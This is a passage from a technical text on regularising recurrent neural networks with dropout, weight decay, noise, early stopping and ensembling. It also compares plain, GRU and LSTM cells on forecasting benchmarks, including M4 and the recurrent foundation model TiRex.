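In a recurrent network, the position of the dropout mask matters because the same units act at every step. If dropout applies a new mask to the carried state at each step and keeps each component with probability 0.9, a stored value survives 12 steps with probability 0.28 and 50 steps with probability 0.005. A value that survives 50 steps has been divided by 0.9 fifty times, which makes it 194 times too large unless the network compensates. The error signal passes back through the same masks, so dropout in this position can cut the path that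 gates are meant to keep open.

### Three ways to protect the memory

Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals (2014) applied dropout only to the connections into and out of each recurrent layer, with a new mask at every step. They left the recurrent connections unmasked so that dropout would not disturb the carried state or its gradient as they pass through time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) report in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* that this improved results on a wide range of tasks. The method also let researchers use larger networks, whereas they had previously kept networks small to avoid overfitting.

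The recurrent weights get no direct regularisation this way, and Gal and Ghahramani found that networks trained like this still overfitted. They take a Bayesian view, treating the weights as uncertain and using one random draw of them for each training sequence. Because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, the same units must be dropped at every step too. Their method therefore draws one mask each for the inputs, the recurrent connections and the outputs, and keeps all three fixed for the whole sequence.

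In an LSTM, the recurrent mask applies to h_{t−1} where it enters the gates and the candidate, but not to the cell state, so the direct path through the forget gate stays intact. In a plain network, h_{t−1} is the only memory, so masked units pass nothing forward for that sequence, while the rest can hold a value for as long as their weights allow. Masking changes the Jacobian from D_t W to D_t W M/(1 − p), where M is the diagonal mask matrix and p is the dropout rate. Dropout can therefore shrink the error signal or, through the division by 1 − p, enlarge it.

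With this method, Gal and Ghahramani reached a test perplexity of 73.4 on the Penn Treebank, which they believed was the best result for a single model at the time. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A forecaster can also leave dropout on after training and run the network many times with different masks. The average of the runs is the forecast, and their spread indicates the model's uncertainty.

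Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, mask only the new information. In the LSTM this gives

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ d(c̃_t)

where d stands for dropout. In the GRU, d applies to the candidate h̃_t. The mask can stop the network from writing a value, but it never erases one already stored, and the derivative along the direct path is still f_t. The program can therefore draw a new mask at every step.

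### Where the mask goes, in tests

Semeniuta and colleagues compared this method with Gal and Ghahramani's and with one from Moon and colleagues (2015), which masks the cell state itself. They first tested the methods, with a dropout rate of 0.5, on the temporal-order task, in which a network must report which of four ordered pairs a sequence contained.

Masking the new update worked perfectly on sequences of 15 and 30 steps, and so did Gal and Ghahramani's method. With one mask per sequence on the cell state, the LSTM scored 100% in training but only 25% on 15-step test sequences, no better than guessing. Rescaling at test time caused this drop, which could be mistaken for severe overfitting. In training, the units that the mask kept could hold their values unchanged. Testing removed the mask and halved every state at each step to compensate, which leaves 0.1% of a value after ten steps.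 With a new cell-state mask at every step, the network needed 10 to 20 times as many iterations to learn the 15-step task and did not learn the 30-step one.

Semeniuta and colleagues say that plain networks avoid this problem because they overwrite their hidden state at every step. This is true of units that mostly recompute their state, but a plain unit that holds a value through a strong connection to itself would still lose that value whenever a new mask removed it.

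They then trained single-layer LSTMs with 256 cells on the Penn Treebank. They tried each method at two dropout rates, with masks drawn either per step or per sequence, and the table gives each method's lowest test perplexity across these four settings.

| Recurrent dropout applied to | No other dropout | With dropout on inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125.2 | 89.5 |
| Cell state (Moon and colleagues) | 108.7 | 99.9 |
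| Previous hidden state (Gal and Ghahramani) | 112.5 | 88.4 |
| New update (Semeniuta and colleagues) | 96.8 | 87.0 |

Ordinary dropout on the inputs and outputs, close to what Zaremba and colleagues recommend, accounts for most of the improvement. Also masking the update lowered perplexity by only another 2.5, and doing so at the higher rate of 0.5 raised perplexity to at least 95.5. Masking the hidden state with one mask per sequence, as Gal and Ghahramani intended, gave a perplexity of 114.0 alone and 89.7 when combined with ordinary dropout, so it brought no further improvement in this test.

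These results show where dropout does the least damage to memory. But they come from the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words, so they are weak evidence of how much dropout helps a network trained on a hundred months of sales.

### Dropout in forecasting tests

The evidence from forecasting is thinner and less consistent. In *A Gated Recurrent Unit Approach to Bitcoin Price Prediction*, Dutta, Kumar and Basu (2019) predicted the next day's Bitcoin price from the previous 30 days of 15 variables, including the number of Bitcoin transactions, the gold price and Google searches. They trained the models on data from 2010 to mid-2018 and tested them on the first half of 2019. The table gives root mean squared errors on scaled prices. The LSTM and the GRUs with dropout had a recurrent dropout rate of 0.1.

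| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| GRU with recurrent dropout | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Two-layer GRU with dropout | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| LSTM with recurrent dropout | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.034 | 0.041 |

For the one-layer GRU, dropout raised the training error and lowered the test error, as a method that reduces overfitting should. But the improvement of 0.002 is too small to mean much, since the same network's test error ranged from 0.016 to 0.019 when only the number of past days in the input changed. Dutta and colleagues call 30 days the best choice, although their figures are slightly better for 15.

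The design has other weaknesses. The researchers scaled the data before splitting it, so the scaling used information from the test period. They also chose the activation function by its test error. They report only one test period and no repeated runs, and they omit the obvious benchmark for a daily price, a forecast that repeats the last price.

In *The effects of regularisation on RNN models for time series forecasting*, Carpenter, Luo and Wang (2021) found a larger effect in Covid-19 data. They tested six regularisation methods and got the best results from a GRU with 20% dropout. For a GRU trained on only 28 days of data, dropout reduced the root mean squared error by 23%. A gain this large is plausible with so little data, but picking the best of six methods tends to exaggerate its advantage. Epidemic curves in different places also have much in common, so the result is close to evidence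 from a single case.

Dropout did not help in other tests. Zheng had 550 training sequences of up to 700 steps and tried dropout rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 after the last recurrent layer. All three increased both training and validation error, so Zheng did not use dropout. Zheng gives no figures for this comparison, and validation error varied about twofold across repeated runs of the final model, from 0.000093 to 0.000197. Some of the differences between dropout rates could therefore be due to chance.

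*A Distance Correlation-Based Approach to Characterize the Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tested recurrent networks on simulated series with known structure. Adding 20% dropout to the final layer did not change the general findings. Errors still grew as the series depended on longer lags, and the network still modelled series badly if past shocks had long-lasting effects or if volatility changed over time. Dropout was unlikely to fix this because it reduces overfitting, and the network was failing to capture a pattern.

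*DropoutTS* (2026) automatically adapts dropout to each training example. On a standard set of hourly data from electricity transformers, it lowered the mean squared error of a 2021 forecasting model by 16% to 25%, depending on the forecast horizon. For TimeMixer, a more accurate model from 2024, results ranged from a 2% improvement to a slight worsening. This suggests that models with larger errors have more to gain, although the comparison did not include an LSTM or GRU.

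Engineers who use dropout in a GRU often follow Zaremba and colleagues in keeping it off the recurrent path. In *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction*, Christodoulides, Deliparaschos and colleagues (2026) forecast how a radio channel changes as its users move. They mask only the inputs, because masking recurrent connections can disrupt the continuity the network should learn. They choose the dropout rate, number of hidden units, learning rate, batch size and input length by validation error.

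### Weight decay

Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each update also shrinks every weight slightly:

new W = (1 − ηλ)W − η ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is the gradient of the original loss. Large weights let a network react sharply to small differences between training examples, and weight decay makes that costly. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian derivation of dropout also leads to a penalty of this kind.

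The effect is easy to calculate for a series with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between neighbouring values. The best linear forecast from the last value is ρ times that value. With weight decay, and half the mean squared error as the loss, the coefficient becomes

a = ρ / (1 + λ)

For ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.06, it falls from 0.9 to 0.85. This reduction makes little difference in a single forecast, and it may help if a short series has made the estimate of ρ too high.

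A recurrent weight acts once at every step, so the same reduction has a much larger effect on memory. A linear unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 keeps 28% of a value after 12 steps, and one with a weight of 0.85 keeps 14%. The error signal on its way back shrinks by the same factor. Weight decay on the recurrent matrix therefore reduces variance and changes the gradient flow at the same time. It makes explosions less likely, which is why some researchers use it, as Cheng and colleagues note, but it makes vanishing worse. (The penalty of Pascanu and colleagues, by contrast, pushes the error signal to keep its length.)

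Gated networks can avoid most of this effect. A forget gate's value depends largely on its bias, so if weight decay excludes the biases, shrinking the gate's weights only makes it respond less to the inputs. With a bias of 2.4, the gate stays near 0.92 and its cell keeps 35% of a value after 12 steps. If decay also applies to the bias and halves it, the gate falls to 0.77 and the cell keeps only 4%. In either kind of network, decay on the output weights scales the error signals from all distances equally, so it does not shorten the memory.

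Christodoulides and colleagues tested a stricter limit, a cap on the spectral norm of the matrix that carries the old state into a GRU's candidate state. They corrupted some of the inputs and then let the network forecast from its own outputs. With the cap, the hidden state strayed about 15% less on average from its undisturbed path, but the uncapped GRU forecast more accurately.

### Input noise

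A program can also add a little random noise to the inputs each time it uses a training window. The network then never receives exactly the same 84 windows twice, which makes them harder to memorise. For a linear forecast, independent noise of variance s² on each input changes the average squared error to

(y − Σ w_j x_j)² + s² Σ w_j²

so it is equivalent to weight decay with a strength of s². It cannot supply new information, such as what a ninth January would have looked like.

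In a recurrent network, the noise also builds up in the hidden state. A linear unit that adds each input at full strength accumulates more noise the longer its memory is, so training with noise pushes it towards a shorter memory and a smaller gradient over many time steps. The noise reduces this gradient indirectly, by changing the weights the network learns, while a mask on the carried state interrupts the gradient itself.

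A gated unit that acts as a smoother behaves in the opposite way. It scales its input by 1 − z, and the noise variance in its state falls from 5% of s² at z = 0.9 to 0.5% at z = 0.99. A longer memory makes the unit less sensitive to noise, so noisy training need not shorten that memory. The risk is that its forecasts react too slowly.

### Early stopping

With early stopping, the program checks the validation error after each pass through the data and keeps the weights from the best pass. It usually stops training after a set number of passes, called the patience, without improvement. Zheng did much the same by training for a fixed 1,500 passes and keeping the model with the lowest loss.

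The method works because gradient descent learns some things faster than others. Near a minimum, if the loss has curvature κ in some direction, the weights have covered a share

1 − (1 − ηκ)^k

of the distance to the minimum after k updates. With a learning rate η of 0.1, 50 updates cover 99.5% of the distance where κ is 1, but only 5% where κ is 0.01. Strong patterns that recur throughout the data tend to produce high curvature. Stopping early keeps them and leaves out much of the fine adjustment to individual months.

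The effects of distant inputs can be slow to learn because their gradients are weak. Early stopping can end training before the network learns them, even though it doesn't change the formula for the Jacobians. The GRU that Fan and colleagues trained with some short gaps needed about 60 passes before its validation accuracy jumped. A patience of three passes, which Gjermëni used, would probably have stopped training long before that.

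Zheng found similar plateaus when comparing training algorithms. With gradient descent plus momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the validation error did not begin to fall visibly until about 300 passes. With a variant called Adagrad, it took about 600. A flat validation error can therefore mean that the network has not yet begun to learn. If the training error is also high and flat, waiting longer before stopping or changing the learning rate is better than adding more regularisation.

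Early stopping also needs a validation period, which leaves fewer months for training when the series is short. A forecaster can then add those months back by retraining on all the data before the test period, using the number of passes that worked best in validation.

### Averaging over random starts

Networks with the same design and data end up with different weights if they start from different random values. Averaging their forecasts cancels part of the difference. If each of K networks has forecasts with variance v, and any two have a correlation of c, the variance of the average is

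v(c + (1 − c)/K)

With c = 0.5, averaging five networks cuts the variance to 60% of v and averaging ten cuts it to 55%, but no number of networks gets it below 50%. The networks all learned from the same few years, so they share any mistakes that result from those years, and averaging removes only the variation that comes from training. Zheng's twofold spread between identical runs suggests that this variation can still be worth removing, and a forecaster who trains only one network cannot tell whether it turned out better than most by chance.

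Averaging the forecasts of several networks can work better than training another network to combine them. Hewamalage and colleagues describe 2017 experiments in which Smyl trained a pool of LSTMs that each specialised in different series. Smyl tried using a further network to choose among them, merge their forecasts or set the weight given to each, and reported that none of these methods worked well. Plain averages and averages weighted by each network's training loss worked better, with encouraging results on the monthly M3 series. A combining network also has weights to learn, so it can overfit too.

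Averaging is the only one of these methods that doesn't change how each network is trained, so it has no effect on gradient flow. If the error signal is too weak for any of the networks to learn a yearly pattern, their average will lack that pattern too.

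## Plain and gated networks tested on forecasting data

In direct comparisons on forecasting data, gated networks are at most slightly more accurate than plain ones, so accuracy alone can't explain why forecasters switched.

### Series that need only a short window

In 2001, Felix Gers, Douglas Eck and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on two standard forecasting problems. One series recorded the fluctuations of a far-infrared laser. The other was the Mackey–Glass series, which comes from the equation

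dy/dt = 0.2 y(t − τ) / (1 + y(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1 y(t)

The delay τ is usually 17, so the rate of change depends only on the current value and the value 17 time units earlier. A feedforward network whose input window covers both has almost all the information needed to forecast the series.

The LSTM received one value at a time and had to remember earlier ones. It did clearly worse than feedforward networks that received a window of past values, according to the extracts in Machine Learning Mastery's *On the Suitability of Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. The LSTM learned the basic oscillation of each series but could not follow the signal accurately, and adding memory cells made little difference.

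Gers, Eck and Schmidhuber explained that the network would have to store every input from the last τ steps and overwrite each one at the right moment. Gates are poorly suited to this. A forget gate near 1 can hold one value for a long time, but with one observation per time unit the network must hold 17 values at once and use each one 17 steps after it arrives. The researchers noted that a few recent values often contain all the relevant information in benchmark series, and advised using the LSTM only where window methods fail.

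The LSTM's cells may not have been the main obstacle on this series. In *Training Recurrent Networks by Evolino*, Schmidhuber, Wierstra and colleagues searched for an LSTM's internal weights by repeatedly mutating the best candidates, and fitted the output weights by linear regression. With 30 cells, the LSTM's normalised error 84 steps ahead was 0.0019, so good weights existed, but the paper does not report how close gradient descent could get to them. An echo state network with 1,000 ungated units and fixed random recurrent weights had an even lower error, about 0.00006.

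### Forecasting electricity and telephone load

Bianchi and colleagues compared plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs on three real datasets of telephone and electricity load. One dataset held 137,444 measurements of electricity supply in Rome, taken every ten minutes. Another held the hourly load of a US energy supplier, with temperature as an extra input. For both electricity series, the networks had to forecast the load 24 hours ahead. The researchers trained them on four months of the Rome data and eleven months of the US data, then tested them on one month of each.

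The plain, GRU and LSTM networks were given similar numbers of parameters, from about 1,800 to 10,000. With roughly 3,900 parameters, for example, a network had 60 plain units, 35 GRU units or 30 LSTM units. Each type was tested in 500 random configurations, which varied the learning rate, dropout, weight penalties and other settings.

Hewamalage and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the LSTM and GRU performed similarly, and that the plain network was comparable to both and faster to train. On the three artificial series, the LSTM was the most accurate on one and an echo state network was the most accurate on the other two. The plain network came second on one of those two, a sum of sine waves.

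However, the experiment was a weak test of long memory. The backward pass covered 20 to 60 steps, but a day in the Rome data has 144, so the error signal could not travel back a full day through the hidden state of any network. The researchers instead removed the daily cycle by subtracting the value from 24 hours before. A weekly cycle of 1,008 steps remained, which was also much too long for the gradient to span in any of the three network types.

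The comparison also gives little information about how reliably each type trains. After choosing the settings, Bianchi and colleagues trained each network ten times and reported only the best test result, so a network that failed in nine of the ten runs could still look good.

### Six competition datasets

The broadest comparison comes from Hewamalage and colleagues, who trained global networks on data from six forecasting competitions:

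- CIF 2016, with 72 monthly series, most of them artificial and the rest from banking
- Wikipedia web traffic, with 997 daily series
- M3, with 1,428 monthly series
- NN5, with 111 daily series of cash withdrawals in the UK
- Tourism, with 366 monthly series
- M4, with 48,000 monthly series

They combined each type of cell with several network designs and three training algorithms, and ran most combinations with and without first removing seasonality. Each final forecast was the median of the forecasts from ten random starts. Their LSTM had peephole connections, which let the gates use the cell state directly.

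The LSTM had the best average rank, followed by the GRU and then the plain cell, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.101). If the three cells were equally good, differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

The table gives the lowest average SMAPE that each type reached on each dataset in any configuration. Choosing configurations by their test error makes all the figures somewhat too low, but each type had nearly the same number of attempts.

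| Cell | CIF | Web traffic | M3 | NN5 | Tourism | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.28 | 45.69 | 14.20 | 22.13 | 19.44 | 13.42 |
| GRU | 10.30 | 45.62 | 14.11 | 21.84 | 19.50 | 13.38 |
| LSTM | 10.23 | 45.68 | 14.19 | 21.53 | 19.76 | 13.39 |

The plain cell's error was within 0.1 percentage points of the best gated cell's on four datasets and was the lowest on Tourism. It was clearly higher only on NN5, by 0.6 points.

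The plain network came this close despite two apparent handicaps. In the paper's equations, its hidden state uses a sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, instead of tanh. The initial weights were also tiny, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0008. A random recurrent matrix with such weights for 50 units has a spectral norm of about 0.01, so at the start of training less than 1% of the error signal would remain after one step back. A gated cell with equally small weights and zero biases keeps about half its state at each step.

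*What is the best RNN-cell structure to forecast each time series behavior?* (2022) compared 20 recurrent structures and recommended a new variant called SLIM.

### When the network reads one value at a time

Many of these networks received a whole window of past values at each step. One design instead read a single value at a time and computed its loss only from the forecast at the end. The error signal then had to travel back through the series from the last step, so gates should have helped most in this design.

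The next table shows the published SMAPE values for this design, averaged over the three training algorithms. It covers M3, whose series have a yearly season of 12 steps, and NN5, whose 735-day series have a weekly season.

| Cell | M3, seasonality removed | M3, seasonality left in | NN5, seasonality removed | NN5, seasonality left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.9 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 24.5 |
| GRU | 14.3 | 16.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |
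| LSTM | 14.4 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 25.0 |

Both gated cells did better than the plain one when the researchers removed seasonality first. When the networks had to learn the seasonality themselves, the gap nearly disappeared on M3, and the plain cell was slightly ahead on NN5. The gated cells therefore showed no clear advantage in carrying a yearly pattern through 12 state updates. Each average includes only three results, so the smaller differences mean little.

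On M3, removing seasonality lowered the error by 1.4 to 2.1 points, while changing the cell changed it by at most 0.5. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks can learn seasonality on their own if all the series share the same pattern and cover the same dates, as in NN5. Otherwise, they recommend removing it first.

### Failures in training

In most of these experiments, the researchers tuned the number of units, but an LSTM has more parameters than a plain network with the same number of units. They therefore repeated part of the comparison on four datasets, tuning the total number of parameters between 2,000 and 25,000 instead. The ranking stayed the same, and the differences were again not significant (p = 0.174).

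But the plain network failed badly on web traffic in this second comparison. Its SMAPE was 129.2, compared with 45.8 for the GRU and 45.9 for the LSTM. The plain network had scored 45.8 in the same design when the number of units was tuned instead, so the cell could forecast these series. The forecast was the median of ten runs, so one unlucky random start can't explain the failure, but a poor choice of settings could, because all ten runs shared the same settings.

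Some gated networks also failed. On the Tourism data with seasonality left in, all four GRU designs trained with the Adagrad algorithm had an SMAPE of 199.97 out of a maximum of 200, so their forecasts must have been close to zero or far too large. Plain networks with the same designs and training algorithm scored between 22 and 50, and LSTMs between 23 and 41. Of the three cells, only the LSTM never failed completely in these experiments. This is some evidence that the LSTM trains more reliably, but it does not show that gated networks in general do.

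### Comparison with ARIMA, ETS and linear regression

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a stacked LSTM, in which one or more recurrent layers take a moving window of past values as input and produce a forecast at every step. They train it on data without seasonality, using COCOB, an algorithm that sets its own learning rates. The table compares versions of this design using each type of cell with three benchmarks. The global linear regression uses as many past values as the networks' input window contains.

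| Method | CIF | Web traffic | M3 | NN5 | Tourism | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 11.70 | 47.96 | 14.25 | 25.91 | 19.74 | 13.08 |
| ETS | 11.88 | 53.50 | 14.14 | 21.57 | 19.02 | 13.53 |
| Global linear regression | 12.89 | 47.47 | 14.36 | 22.41 | 21.10 | 13.75 |
| Stacked plain network | 10.57 | 47.38 | 14.93 | 23.59 | 21.72 | 14.24 |
| Stacked GRU | 10.54 | 46.73 | 14.67 | 22.18 | 21.66 | 14.57 |
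| Stacked LSTM | 10.40 | 47.14 | 14.44 | 21.61 | 21.12 | 14.13 |

The stacked LSTM was more accurate than the stacked plain network on all six datasets, although the margin was below 0.3 points on three of them. The LSTM beat ARIMA and ETS on CIF and web traffic, and almost matched ETS on NN5. On M3, Tourism and M4, both statistical methods were more accurate than the LSTM.

Other designs did better on some datasets, but few of the gains were statistically significant. On CIF, M3, Tourism and M4, no network was significantly better than either ARIMA or ETS. On NN5, some networks significantly beat ARIMA but none beat ETS. On web traffic, several networks, including some plain ones, significantly beat both methods.

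Every network was significantly worse than both methods on M4, even though a few had a lower average error than ETS. The significance test compares the methods series by series, so a network can do worse on most series and still have a lower average if ETS makes some very large errors.

The linear regression shows how much accuracy is possible without recurrence. It was slightly more accurate than the stacked LSTM on M3, about equal on Tourism and clearly more accurate on M4, although its only preprocessing was to divide each series by its mean. The LSTM had a large advantage on CIF and smaller ones on NN5 and web traffic. Much of these networks' accuracy therefore comes from using a window of past values and training on many series.

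The networks also took far longer than ARIMA and ETS. On NN5, the best network took 14.3 hours for preprocessing, tuning, training and testing, with nearly three quarters of that time spent on tuning. ARIMA took 18 minutes and ETS took 53 seconds.

### What the M4 winner owed to its gates

The forecaster with which Slawek Smyl won the M4 competition in 2018 combined LSTM layers with exponential smoothing. For a monthly series, the smoothing part keeps a current level ℓ_t and a seasonal factor s_t for each month of the year:

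ℓ_t = α y_t / s_t + (1 − α) ℓ_{t−1}

s_{t+12} = γ y_t / ℓ_t + (1 − γ) s_t

Here y_t is the observed value, and α and γ control how quickly the level and the seasonal factors change. The program divides the recent values by the level and the seasonal factors before passing them to the network. The network predicts a correction, r, for each future month, and the forecast k months ahead is

ŷ_{t+k} = ℓ_t × s_{t+k} × r_k

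If the level is 200, the December factor is 1.3 and the network's correction is 1.02, the December forecast is about 265.

In Smyl's hybrid, each series has its own smoothing parameters and initial seasonal factors, while many series share the network's weights. Gradient descent on the forecast error fits all of them together, so the preprocessing and the network can adapt to each other. In an ordinary pipeline, the forecaster removes seasonality before training and leaves that step fixed.

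The smoothing part also retains much of the long-term information that gates might otherwise have to preserve. A seasonal factor passes from one January to the next in a single update, so the LSTM's state does not have to preserve the yearly pattern through 12 updates. The level keeps a summary of the series' history outside the network. Older information in both the seasonal factors and the level fades at rates that stay fixed after training, as it does in a leaky unit.

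The winning entry also averaged a pool of specialised networks, and Smyl's networks had skip connections, which let information bypass some layers. A competition ranks complete systems, so the win does not show how much each part contributed. To measure how much the gates contributed, someone would have to replace the LSTM cells with plain ones and keep everything else the same.

Indirect evidence suggests that gates alone would not have been enough. On the monthly M4 data, the best ordinary LSTM or GRU tested by Hewamalage and colleagues had an SMAPE of 13.38, worse than ARIMA's 13.08.

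Smyl won the earlier CIF 2016 competition with two global LSTM models, one for each forecast horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues later found that plain networks also beat ARIMA and ETS on the CIF data, with errors almost as low as the LSTM's. This suggests that gates were not essential to that win either.

### Why forecasters switched

Forecasters preferred gated networks partly for theoretical reasons. Hewamalage and colleagues report that Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl chose LSTM cells for their 2020 work on groups of similar series because gradients vanish in plain cells. This is a valid concern for long sequences, but it matters less when the input window covers a full season or the forecaster has removed seasonality, both of which are common.

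Success in other fields was probably more persuasive. Gated networks had far outperformed plain ones on raw speech in the 2014 comparison by Chung and colleagues, and they had become standard in language processing. Forecasters borrowed whole designs from language processing. Amazon's DeepAR forecasting model, for instance, uses the sequence-to-sequence arrangement from machine translation, where one network reads the input and another produces the output.

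The advantage of gated networks in language may not carry over to forecasting. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that gates may help more in language because its dependencies can be highly nonlinear and abrupt. A word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas electricity load usually resembles the load at the same time on previous days.

Software libraries such as Keras and TensorFlow probably made the switch easier, because they provide ready-made plain, GRU and LSTM layers. A gated layer trains more slowly, but tuning already takes most of the time. If a forecaster doesn't know how far back the useful information lies, even a small and uncertain gain can justify using an LSTM.

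Smyl's competition wins then gave the LSTM a track record in forecasting itself. The M4 result also changed forecasters' opinion of neural networks in general, which simpler methods had usually beaten for years. The result was much stronger evidence for combining networks with statistical methods than for choosing one recurrent cell over another.

### Recurrent forecasters in 2026

Much current research concerns pretrained forecasting models, also called foundation models. These train on a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Most use transformers, networks that process a sequence through attention, a learned weighting of all its positions, instead of passing a state from step to step.

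*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, a survey published in July 2026, describes TiRex, from a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, as the first and so far only recurrent foundation model for forecasting. TiRex has 35 million parameters and uses the sLSTM, one of the two cells in the xLSTM family.

The sLSTM replaces a sigmoid gate, which can't exceed 1, with an exponential one, which can. To keep the state from growing without limit, the cell also tracks the total weight of everything it has stored:

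c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t c̃_t

n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t

The output depends on the ratio c_t / n_t, a weighted average of the stored values. If the forget gate is 1 and the accumulated weight n is 10, a new value with an input gate of e³, or about 20, makes up two thirds of the average. An ordinary LSTM's input gate could give it a weight of at most 1. The sLSTM can therefore revise its memory sharply when an important value arrives, without first closing the forget gate.

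TiRex also shortens the path that information has to travel by dividing the series into patches (blocks of consecutive values) and reading one patch at each step. With patches of 32 values, for example, a history of 8,192 values would take 256 steps. Like the moving window in older networks, this reduces how much memory the recurrent state must provide.

When forecasting, TiRex treats future patches as missing values instead of feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, so early errors do not build up later in the forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues had found a similar benefit in much smaller networks, where those that fed each forecast back in were significantly less accurate than those that produced all the forecasts at once.

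*TiRex-2* (2026) extends the model to several related series at a time and to streaming data, where new values keep arriving. The new model's 12 blocks alternate between the two xLSTM cells, the sLSTM and the mLSTM. The mLSTM stores a matrix instead of a single number per unit. The developers pretrained the model for 700,000 steps on two GPUs, then adapted it to histories of 8,192 values and forecasts of 512.

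They tested it on two public benchmarks, fev-bench and GIFT-Eval. Its competitors on GIFT-Eval included the original TiRex and the transformers TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2-Synth and PatchTST-FM. *Xihe* (2025) had earlier reported that the three largest versions of another attention-based model beat every competing model in its comparison on zero-shot GIFT-Eval forecasts, in both average error and the accuracy of the predicted range of outcomes.

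Such benchmarks cannot show whether gates or attention forecast better, because the models also differ in size, training data and preprocessing. Training data matters especially in zero-shot tests, because the results are misleading if a model was trained on the benchmark series. *Xihe* counts a model as zero-shot only if its pretraining data contained neither the training nor the test part of the benchmark.

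Recurrent models have a practical advantage on streaming data, regardless of which type of model is more accurate. Their state has a fixed size, so each new patch requires the same amount of computation however long the history is. A standard transformer has to store and attend to more values as the history grows, unless it discards the oldest ones. Plain recurrent networks also have this advantage, but none was among the models named as competitors to *TiRex-2*.
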